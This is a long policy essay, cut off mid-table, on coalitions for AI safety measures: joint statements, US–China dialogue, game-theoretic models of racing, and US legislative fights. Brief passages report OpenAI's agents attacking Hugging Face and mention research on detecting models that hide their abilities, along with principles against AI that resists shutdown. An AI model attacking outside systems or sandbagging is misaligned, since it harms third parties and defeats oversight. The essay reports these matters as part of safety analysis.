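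In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor had explained why it is hard to find a "middle ground" between their view and *AI 2027*. The joint text is consistent with this, because the two teams looked for measures that made sense in both futures rather than moving to a middle position.

Both teams forecast that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but AI has already solved open problems in physics. This barely weakens their agreement on audits, because neither team based its support on an expectation of slow AI progress.

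The joint text doesn't address the hardest questions, such as who should be able to stop a release after a bad audit or how fast companies should develop AI. Within a year, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, was calling for a pause in AI research and development. The joint text doesn't commit Narayanan and Kapoor to supporting one.

### Research that rivals can share

Parties agree more easily on a measure when they have to give up little for it. In May 2026 Singapore's government brought together researchers from rival countries and companies to decide which problems in AI safety most need study. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the resulting report. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and of Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance, though they took part as individuals and did not necessarily speak for their employers.

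*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) argues that rivals can often share safety research at "little to no competitive cost", except where it would reveal valuable trade secrets. An American company that learns how to detect when a model is hiding its abilities loses little if a Chinese company learns the same thing, and both are safer. Even a small gain is enough to meet the joining condition here, because each company gives up almost nothing.

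The list of priorities can win support partly because it combines research on different problems. It covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, but also sexual images of children and chatbots that reinforce vulnerable users' harmful beliefs. A reader with almost any of the main worries about AI will find some of the research they want. The contributors also give sceptics a reason to support it. Doubts about whether AI agents are reliable are holding back their use, and research that eased those doubts could appeal to someone like D.

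Research can also help when people disagree about policy. People who fear coups and people who fear bioweapons disagree about whether companies should publish their models' weights, but both can support the research Casper and Mindermann recommend on removing dangerous knowledge from open models so that users can't easily restore it. If that research succeeded, published models would help attackers less, and the two groups would have less to disagree about.

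The contributors describe their report as "not a policy document". They also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and more accountability to use them. Agreement on research therefore doesn't address one of the main problems they identify, that companies don't always apply what researchers already know.

### What Washington and Beijing both want

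Governments that compete over AI have begun to name some of the same dangers. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece from a security policy centre in Geneva, lists four that recur in many countries' policies: cyberattacks on critical systems, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators can't control. It also finds growing support for testing powerful models before release and reporting serious incidents quickly. Its main source is a report that argues for a global agreement on these risks, so the piece may overstate the convergence, though it acknowledges that the countries' legal rules are often incompatible.

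When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity, while Xi said that it must develop under human control. Even a leader who thinks an AI takeover is a fantasy may want a way to find out whether a cyberattack came from the other government or from a runaway program.

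The United States and China gave their dialogue different names. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American statement announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese statement announcing an "AI Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for all AI. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to the new term. Researchers use the word for AI far beyond human ability, so a reader who knows that usage might think the two countries had agreed to discuss such systems. The Chinese statement suggests a broader subject.

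The summit produced no major breakthroughs (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Trump and Xi went a little further when they met again in Shenzhen in November. The US treasury secretary said both want humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). A person could choose each target, or just press a button every time a computer recommends a strike. The leaders have agreed on a principle but not on a specific rule, so they may have different ideas of what they promised.

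### Are shared measures too weak to matter?

One objection is that a measure everyone accepts must be too weak to prevent a catastrophe. The example partly supports this objection. Audits are the only single measure in the table that A, B and C would all accept, and each would still estimate a 9% risk with audits in place. Someone who starts at 95%, roughly where MIRI's leaders are, would still estimate a risk of 85.5% if audits cut it by a tenth.

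A weak measure can be worth having, but it does harm if it replaces a stronger one. Suppose A expects a net benefit of 5 points from a treaty and gives it a 30% chance. Audits would bring A a net half point, but A loses 0.05 points for every percentage point they take off the treaty's chances. A should therefore oppose audits if they would lower those chances by more than ten percentage points, for instance by letting politicians say they have dealt with the problem. If audits instead raised the treaty's chances by ten percentage points, they would be worth twice as much to A.

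So A's answer depends on whether small agreements tend to grow. GCSP argues that they do, citing aviation, nuclear safety and disease monitoring, where governments started with narrow, practical rules and built on them. But these are all successes, and counting only successes makes growth look more likely than it is. A better estimate would also include agreements that stayed narrow.

Audits make growth more likely because they produce evidence. B might start to share C's fears if auditors found secret loyalties in several models, while C might worry less if they found none after years of looking. In this way, a measure that everyone supports for different reasons can reduce the disagreement that made it necessary. This works only if the auditors have enough access and can publish what they find.

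Much of the weakness also comes from what happens after a test. In June 2026 Trump signed an order for a voluntary scheme that would let the government examine frontier models for up to 30 days before release, but it rejects any requirement for official permission. Amodei's proposed law would let the government block a dangerous model. Supporters of either could say they favour testing before release, but under the voluntary scheme a company could still release a model that failed the test.

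People who agree for different reasons can still pass a strong law. In 1973 the US Congress passed the Endangered Species Act almost unanimously, and between them its supporters held all the views in Sunstein's example. Five years later, the Supreme Court ruled that the Act required the government to stop work on Tennessee's nearly finished Tellico Dam, which had already cost tens of millions of dollars, because it threatened a small fish called the snail darter. Many of the Act's supporters had probably been thinking of eagles and bears rather than small fish, and in 1979 Congress exempted the dam.

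## How joint statements are written and what a signature means

A joint statement has no legal force, so its signatories risk less from its exact wording than legislators do. The members of Congress who passed the Endangered Species Act, for example, had to accept the consequences when its wording blocked a dam to protect a small fish. The organisers of a statement can choose vague words that suit many different people, but the vaguer the words, the less readers learn about what the signatories will support. The organisers of three statements about AI made this trade-off in different ways.

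| | Statement on AI Risk (May 2023) | Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | Pacing the Frontier (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Prohibit superintelligence until it meets two conditions | US support for building tools to pace AI development |
| Who signed | Experts and public figures | Experts, public figures and the general public | Employees of frontier AI companies |
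| Signatures | More than 350 at first | Almost 65,000 | 1,324 by early August |
| Heads of OpenAI and Anthropic | Both signed | Neither signed | Anthropic's signed |

### A priority without a remedy

In a March 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the letter attracted more than 30,000 signatures, but few came from the leading AI companies. Sam Altman complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Fortune, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, 2023).

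Two months later, Altman signed a much shorter text, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence of 22 words called for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war. Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei and Geoffrey Hinton also signed, as did Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out that the leaders of Meta did not.

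Dan Hendrycks, who directs the centre, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that the sentence was deliberately short to unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks or how to prevent them. He said a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. Gillian Hadfield, who fears that AI will destroy people's trust in banking and law, could therefore sign the same sentence as Hinton, who fears that AI may want to get rid of people.

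The sentence didn't commit its signatories to any action, so a company head could sign it and approve a bigger training run the same day without breaking a promise. It also didn't specify how much money or effort a "global priority" deserves, and many of the signatories would have disagreed about that.

### A prohibition with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence is more definite. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that should not be lifted until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and there is "strong public buy-in". A short preamble lists fears ranging from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to extinction, so people who expect different catastrophes can each find their concern included.

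People far outside AI research signed the statement. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, among the signatories. None of the company heads whom Max Tegmark had invited signed. Futurism's *Steves Unite* notes that even Elon Musk, who had signed the letter of March 2023, did not sign this one. Some of the companies' researchers did, according to the Future of Life Institute.

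Even the statement's supporters describe it differently. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes Tegmark saying that experts want to "ban" superintelligence. It also quotes Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, saying that "this is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Russell considers it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Both readings fit the text, since a prohibition that ends when a product is safe works much like the rules for new medicines. The two readings would diverge if scientists never agreed that superintelligence was safe.

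Dean Ball, a policy analyst, objected to this vagueness. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* describes Ball's argument that any practical version of the prohibition "would not feel nice to sign". Ball argued that stopping everyone from building superintelligence might require a global body with almost unchecked power. He also didn't see how existing research could continue under a rule that superintelligence must be safe first. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, was surprised, because he had assumed the organisers included that condition to win over people like Ball.

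Tegmark replied that people rightly called for an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". This analogy is a good defence of stating an aim before drafting a law. But Ball objected that every workable law might be worse than the problem, and nobody can answer that without describing at least one such law. The MIRI researchers' designs for an international halt are a more useful reply than the analogy.

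### Asking for the option to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier* makes a smaller request of a more specific audience. It asks the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It says that society "may need the option to buy time" and that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Amodei later cited the attack as a reason to slow down.

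Ball, by then an employee of OpenAI, signed this statement. He did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but he thought it negligent to have no plan for how to do it.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz attributes the letter's wide support to a few choices of wording. The signatories distinguish preparing to slow down from slowing down, write "pace" where others had written "pause" or "shutdown", and never mention extinction. Mowshowitz would have liked the letter to be more explicit, but thinks that would have reduced the number of signatures.

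Nate Soares of MIRI went through the letter clause by clause and called it progress, but still too soft. He thought readers could take "emerging risks" to mean today's misbehaving models, when some signatories meant AI that could destroy humanity. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz also preferred that version, but expected that many signatories would not sign a letter containing the word "stop".

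The pacing statement is more specific than the 2023 statement about what to do, but it leaves the reasons more open. An employee who puts the risk of extinction at zero could sign it because of cyberattacks, but could not honestly sign the 2023 statement, even if they wanted a slowdown. Organisers may therefore be able to add a request without losing supporters if they also remove a claim that some supporters reject.

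### Why the employees signed

The website let people explain why they signed, and a copy made on 28 July contains 70 comments. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted to establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms", and hoped that companies would start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take, or whether automated AI research was the right thing to pace. Achiam hoped that the tools would not be "expansive or excessive", but thought that some capabilities with military uses might already justify pacing. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis.

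The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* concludes from these three comments that signing doesn't mean agreement. The other comments differ even more. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must slow the race "to survive", while Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines fears that many pause proposals would concentrate power, and signed hoping to design one that wouldn't. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wants binding regulation now. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called the endorsement "conflicted" and is deeply wary of what governments might do with the technology.

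The signatories agree about preparing, but a specific policy could quickly divide them. If the government proposed a licence for every large training run, Surraco might welcome it, Achiam might find it excessive, and Drago would want to know who could deny one. Lauren Deason of Meta wrote that people need much more clarity about what pacing means. Research on how to verify a slowdown would probably keep the support of more signatories, because each could use the results to argue for a different policy.

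The comments come from about 6% of the people who had signed by then. People who explain their signature may have stronger opinions or more doubts than those who don't, so the comments don't show how common each view is.

### Why public agreement differs from private agreement

Many people in AI had worried about catastrophic risks long before they signed a statement. Hendrycks described the 2023 statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed such concerns only in private. The organisers said in the preamble that they wanted to create common knowledge that a growing number of experts took the most severe risks seriously. The preamble to the 2025 statement has a similar aim.

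Something is common knowledge, in the sense used in Aumann's theorem, when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, give the example of neighbours who each look through a gap in their curtains and see someone vandalise the courtyard. They all know about the vandalism, but none of them knows that the others do. If they had all been standing in the courtyard, it would be common knowledge.

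Nobody can think through an endless series of beliefs about beliefs, so De Freitas and colleagues tested whether people infer such a series from a public event. In one study, participants watched videos of scenes such as two security guards seeing a coffee spill. When the witnesses were in plain view of each other, 89.5% of participants accepted that the witnesses could hold beliefs about each other's beliefs 18 levels deep. When the witnesses were hidden from each other, 17.5% did. Earlier experiments found that people were more willing to take a risk on a partner's cooperation after a public signal than after a series of private messages.

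When a statement's signatures are public, an engineer at Google can see that an engineer at OpenAI has signed, and knows that the OpenAI engineer can see the same list. If both companies had run confidential staff surveys, each might have found that most of its employees wanted a slowdown without learning what the other company's employees wanted. Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the various companies can all see that the others want to slow down.

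Signatories don't need certainty to coordinate. *Beyond unison*, a paper on joint music-making, describes a condition weaker than common knowledge, called common p-belief. Everyone thinks an event has a probability of at least p, everyone thinks there is a probability of at least p that the others think so too, and so on. If p is close to 1, people can coordinate about as well as they would with common knowledge.

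Readers learn only that the signatories support what the statement says, though. The pacing statement makes it common knowledge that over a thousand employees want the option to slow down, but not that they want to use it, because people like Hadfield signed too. Anonymous signatures reveal even less. Of the 1,134 people who had signed by 28 July, 267 withheld their names, so their colleagues knew how many there were but couldn't approach them.

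Fear can also keep people from signing. Someone at a leading AI company told Tegmark that they would sign the 2025 statement if they weren't worried about the effect on their career. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Tegmark offers such people a conditional signature, which is a promise to sign if a certain number of colleagues do. Suppose ten engineers would each sign if the other nine did. Nobody wants to go first, so an ordinary petition gets no signatures. If all ten privately send Tegmark a conditional promise, he can add all their names at once.

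### When racing stops paying

Common knowledge helps only if the companies would prefer to slow down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls their situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma", a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes the same view to supporters of racing and disputes it.

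The table gives one company's payoffs in that game and in an assurance game, where each player wants to cooperate if the other will. The numbers show only which outcomes the company prefers and by how much.

| The company's choice | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: pace | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: race | 4 | 1 |
| Assurance game: pace | 3 | 0 |
| Assurance game: race | 2 | 1 |

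In the prisoner's dilemma, racing earns a company one point more than slowing down, whatever its rival does. A public statement can't change that. Even if the company were certain that its rival would slow down, it would race, because racing would earn it 4 points instead of 3.

The only difference in the assurance game is that racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4, because winning the race is dangerous. Suppose a safe victory is worth 4, losing control of the AI is worth −6, and a winner who rushed has a 20% chance of losing control. Racing alone is then worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6, or 2. If the other payoffs stay the same, an executive whose rival paces does better by pacing too once the chance of losing control exceeds 10%. Two executives who differ only in their estimates of the danger could therefore be playing different games.

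In the assurance game, the company's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If p is the chance that the rival paces, pacing is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + 1 × (1 − p), or 1 + p. Pacing is better when 3p is greater than 1 + p, or when p is above one half.

A statement can then change what companies do without changing what they want. If a company sees a 40% chance (p) that its rival will pace, pacing is worth 1.2 and racing 1.4, so it races. If a list of signatures raises p to 60%, pacing is worth 1.8 and racing 1.6, so it paces. But the rival is making the same calculation and will race if it expects the company to race. Each company must therefore believe that the other is reassured, so a private conversation among one company's staff would not be enough.

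The game is also called the stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may leave to chase a hare. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence has this structure, which it calls a trust dilemma. The two stable outcomes are that both sides cooperate or that both race. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives a reason for hope, which is that any change to the payoffs that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt.

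The tools that the pacing signatories want could make trust easier. If inspectors caught a cheating rival early, pacing alone might be worth 0.5 instead of 0, and the company would need only a one in three chance that its rival paced. If pacing alone meant bankruptcy, worth −2, the company would need a three in four chance. More competitors make trust harder. If a company has five rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of pacing, the chance that all five pace is only 33%, and one that races might ruin the others' efforts.

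Roussel and colleagues model two countries' choice between racing and pausing in more detail. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and a full pause carries none, then vary how bad a catastrophe would be, how much the winner gains, how far ahead the leader is and how uncertain the technology is. The results include an assurance game and a case where each country pauses whatever the other does. In a third case, both race because they fear a rival's victory more than a catastrophe, which is most likely when they are almost level. In another, the leader pauses and the country behind keeps racing, hoping to overtake it. Reassurance wouldn't help there, because the country behind prefers to race even if the leader has stopped.

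Roussel and colleagues cite the public statements as evidence that people increasingly see uncontrolled superintelligence as very dangerous. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised two of the cited statements. Their model depends on how the few leaders who would decide whether a country raced see the danger, but signatures are better evidence of what scientists and voters think than of what those leaders think.

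### What a signature can't promise

Signing a statement usually requires little sacrifice, and even a company that intends to race has a reason to sign. In the assurance game, a company that races gets 2 points if its rival paces and only 1 if its rival races too, so it gains by encouraging the rival to pace. A rival that understands this won't take a signature as proof that the signer will pace. A larger sacrifice, such as Anthropic's delay of a training run, is better evidence because a company that planned to race would be less willing to make it.

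What employees risk by signing depends on their employer. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the pacing statement, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, so their employees could sign it more safely than they could the 2025 statement. Management at both companies shared at least its stated aim, so signing it was not a revolt by staff there, though some readers may have taken it for one.

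The signatories were also a small part of the workforce. A count quoted by Mowshowitz, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, estimated that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed, with a much higher share among senior staff. The other employees may disagree, or may never have considered the question. The list also gives almost no evidence about opinion in China, since all but 18 of the 1,134 signatories worked for four American companies.

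Even senior employees can't commit their companies by signing. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist for AI, signed in July, but in September Mark Zuckerberg opposed any coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed and later wrote that no company had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at about the same time. Pachocki could sign without hypocrisy, since the statement calls for shared tools precisely because a company that slows down alone may lose.

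A reader of Mowshowitz's article gave another reason to doubt that the letter would work. When OpenAI's employees demanded Altman's return in 2023, they were pressuring their own board, which needed them. The pacing letter's signatories are trying to influence the US government, which needs them less. The reader compared them to the physicists who had built nuclear weapons but had little political influence when they opposed them.

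Some critics suspect that the signatories are advertising their products as powerful, or seeking rules that would shut out smaller competitors. Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed, rejects both charges in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*. O'Callahan says everyone they know on the list is sincere, and suspects that critics look for hidden motives partly because it would be disturbing if the signatories meant what they signed.

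Sincerity answers the charge of advertising better than it answers the charge about competitors. An engineer can sincerely support a rule that happens to protect a large employer from smaller companies that can't afford to comply. The statement doesn't contain any rules, so critics will have more to examine when somebody drafts one. Krisciunas, who signed, also firmly opposes letting companies write regulation for their own benefit.

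### What followed

Governments paid more attention to catastrophic risk in the months after the 2023 statement. That October, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, and in November 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of possible catastrophic harm from AI. It is hard to say how much the statement contributed. Roose reports that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had met Biden to discuss regulation earlier in May, before the statement came out. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the companies whose leaders had signed the statement kept building more powerful models.

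Signatures on the 2025 statement rose quickly, from about 32,000 when Mowshowitz first wrote about it to almost 65,000. No leading AI power has adopted the prohibition. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called it a "Stop AI" letter, and the statement made some accelerationists less willing to bargain with safety advocates over American law. The Future of Life Institute turned to campaigning for AI regulation in the United States, and in March 2026 a wider coalition published the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

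The pacing statement had 1,324 signatures within about a week, according to Willison. On 4 August, Congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed it in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026) and called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road for AI". The signatories had not asked for mandatory rules, and some of them might oppose the ones Gottheimer has in mind.

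White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers had mixed reactions when Amodei and other leading developers called for a slower pace in September. The United States and China later set up a hotline for AI incidents, a small part of the international effort the signatories had requested. But the Hugging Face breach had given both governments a reason to want a hotline even without the statement.

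## Coalitions that reach beyond researchers

Scientists and company staff can warn that AI is dangerous, but only governments can pass laws about it, and politicians listen most to groups with many voters. In 2026 some researchers joined forces with unions, religious leaders, bereaved parents and politicians from both ends of American politics. A similar mix of groups had helped defeat a measure in Congress the year before, but such coalitions have found it much harder to pass one.

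### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 statement on superintelligence, brought many of these groups together. The groups drafted principles at several workshops, met in New Orleans to approve them and published them in March 2026, according to Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026). *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has 33 principles, and 908 people and 313 organisations have signed it. The signatories include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI work at Microsoft.

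Researchers who fear a loss of control can find most of what they want under the first of its five headings. The signatories repeat the 2025 statement's demand for a conditional prohibition on superintelligence. They also want an off-switch on every powerful system, and no AI that can copy itself, improve itself autonomously or resist shutdown.

Most of the other principles concern people's lives today. Companies would have to test chatbots for any tendency to encourage suicidal thoughts, and label AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work. AI systems could not become legal persons. Governments would not bail out AI companies, and executives could face criminal penalties if their systems caused catastrophic harm.

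People who endorse the same principles can disagree about who is to blame. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" to replace human beings and their families. The campaign group Ekō asks people to sign the principles as a defence against billionaires such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who it says are "treating the entire world as a laboratory" (*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 2026).

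The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, was more cautious. Its Tech Institute supported "the spirit" of the principles but published a separate statement with eight demands. It wanted stronger collective bargaining rights, copyright protection, and a say for workers in AI research and development. It also warned against conceding that AI adoption is inevitable.

The other signatories also agree only with "the spirit of" the principles in the version of the *Pro-Human AI Declaration* that the Future of Life Institute circulated. A church can therefore sign because it supports the clause on family and faith communities, without having a firm opinion about self-improving software.

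The organisers also published a poll of 1,004 likely voters, in which 80% preferred human control with strong oversight and 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated AI. Few people would reject human control with that wording. The poll also found that 69% wanted to prohibit superintelligence until it is proven safe. This is better evidence of support for a particular measure, though the question left out the possible downsides of a prohibition.

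### A resignation and an assembly

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had done research for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic on social media. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The Associated Press's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and that two current Anthropic employees replied in agreement. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, also replied in agreement and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

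A week later, Sanders and Bannon appeared at the Pro-Human Assembly, an all-day event that the Future of Life Institute held in Washington. Curi (2026) had reported the day before, in *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*, that Coxon would also speak. The programme included union leaders, actors, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, the head of the National Association of Evangelicals, and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn.

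The speakers had different hopes for the event. Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, wanted politicians to give safety as much weight as innovation. She cited an agreement with Microsoft that stops the company from training AI on students' data as an example of progress. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, wanted Congress to protect children from both AI and social media. She did not want legislators to offer "a bad AI law" in place of a good law on children's online safety.

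*AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) observed that the speakers largely agreed on the need for safeguards but not on which ones. Sanders talked about the loss of tens of millions of jobs and asked Donald Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon agreed that technology companies had too much power, but wanted to cut China off from American chips. He also thought Congress would take too long and wanted Trump to act by executive order, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026).

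The event brought Sanders and Bannon closer on how urgent the danger was, but their policies are incompatible. The treaty Sanders wants needs China's cooperation, and Chinese officials had just condemned Amodei's proposal to restrict chip sales. An American president who followed Bannon's advice first would probably find that treaty harder to get.

Opponents could also appeal to fear of China. In NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026), Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, says a moratorium would let China overtake the United States. He supports some safeguards but thinks companies, not Congress, should be responsible for safety.

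### Ninety-nine votes against a moratorium

In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a large budget bill. The Senate's version would have made states choose between enforcing their AI laws and receiving federal money for broadband. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

Opposition to the AI moratorium was unusually broad. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and groups from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. WPLN, a public radio station in Nashville, reports that parents whose children had died because of online harms also appealed to senators.

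Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, tried to win over some of its opponents by agreeing with Blackburn on a version that would last five years and let states protect children online and protect artists' voices. Blackburn represents Tennessee, which has a powerful music industry and had already passed a law against AI imitations of singers. But The Star's *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025) reports that these exceptions would have covered only laws that put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A company could have challenged almost any child safety law on that ground.

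Blackburn withdrew from the deal a day later, citing problems with its wording. According to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, Cruz said the deal could have "passed easily" if she had not withdrawn. Cruz then also voted to remove the moratorium, so the final count overstates the Senate's opposition to it. A clearer exception for children and musicians might have divided the opposition and saved the rest of the moratorium.

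In late 2025, supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws tried to attach one to the annual defence bill and failed again. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The groups had beaten the proposal twice in Congress, but they couldn't stop Trump from pursuing the same aim by other means.

### Why a positive law is harder

Suppose ten groups each want a different state AI law. A federal moratorium on such laws would block all ten, so every group has a reason to fight it, and they can do so without discussing which law is best. A federal bill containing only one of the ten would give the other nine groups nothing, and they may oppose it if they think Congress will pass only one AI bill that year.

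Leicht made a similar argument in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, before the 2026 elections. Child safety groups and unions easily agreed that a moratorium was bad, but a union has little reason to support a bill on catastrophic risk when it could have one about jobs. Leicht also doubted that safety advocates could succeed by adding their own clause to another group's bill, because negotiators cut clauses to win the last few votes, and a parents' group is unlikely to risk its whole bill for a paragraph about runaway AI.

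Events in Congress have mostly fitted that prediction. In June 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, drafted a House bill that combined federal AI rules with a three-year override of state laws. A safety group objected that it did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Senators from both parties were discussing a safety bill but disagreed about how far it should go, Gold reported on 11 September in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026). By the end of the month the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

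These failures came in the same month as Coxon's resignation, Amodei's call to slow down and the Pro-Human Assembly. The only measure Congress seemed likely to pass before the elections would have dealt with the cost of electricity for data centres, and News From The States' *Dumbfounds us all* (2026) called it "relatively toothless". Public alarm had evidently made politicians want to act, but it hadn't made clear what they should do.

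States have passed some positive laws. California's SB 53, from September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York passed a similar law that December. Both are much narrower than the Declaration, because they require companies to be open about dangerous work but don't prohibit superintelligence.

The Democrats' victory in the November elections improved the prospects for a federal law, but it would still need Republican support. In a letter to the candidates for Senate leader, Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) expected the party to hold up to 56 seats. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto any bill that passed. Hickenlooper wanted the next leader to have a plan ready on day one that included outside evaluation of AI models and perhaps a ban on recursive self-improvement. The Declaration's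 signatories had asked for something close to that ban in March.

In late November, Senate Democrats were still debating the best approach to AI (Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026). In early December, the party was looking for ways to prevent AI's worst harms (Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). The groups that defeated the moratorium had still not united behind one federal law.

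### What the factions' money bought

Three factions spent heavily on the midterm elections. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) calls them the Tech Right, AI Safety and the AI Populists. The Tech Right wants one light federal law to replace state rules. Its main group, Leading the Future, got $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman. The AI Safety faction wants binding rules for frontier companies. Anthropic gave $40 million to a non-profit in the faction's main network, Public First. The AI Populists think the main problem is who controls AI, and campaigned against candidates they saw as friends of the industry.

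By 6 November, political committees focused on AI had reported spending $72.3 million, $27.9 million of it by the Tech Right and $44.4 million by the other two factions. Leicht had feared that Leading the Future's money would scare politicians away from safety groups, and had thought safety advocates could never match it. But the safety advocates' side outspent the industry's, and Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent.

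Leading the Future lost all three competitive races that Gage lists. The AI Populists seemed to do best, since every candidate they opposed in the general election lost. Gage gives their record as 11 out of 11, but that counts Jon Husted twice because two groups opposed him, so the record covers ten candidates.

These results look less impressive after accounting for party. The table covers the general-election candidates whom Gage names as supported by three groups. It leaves out Leading the Future's wins in safe seats.

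| Group | Position on AI | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|---|
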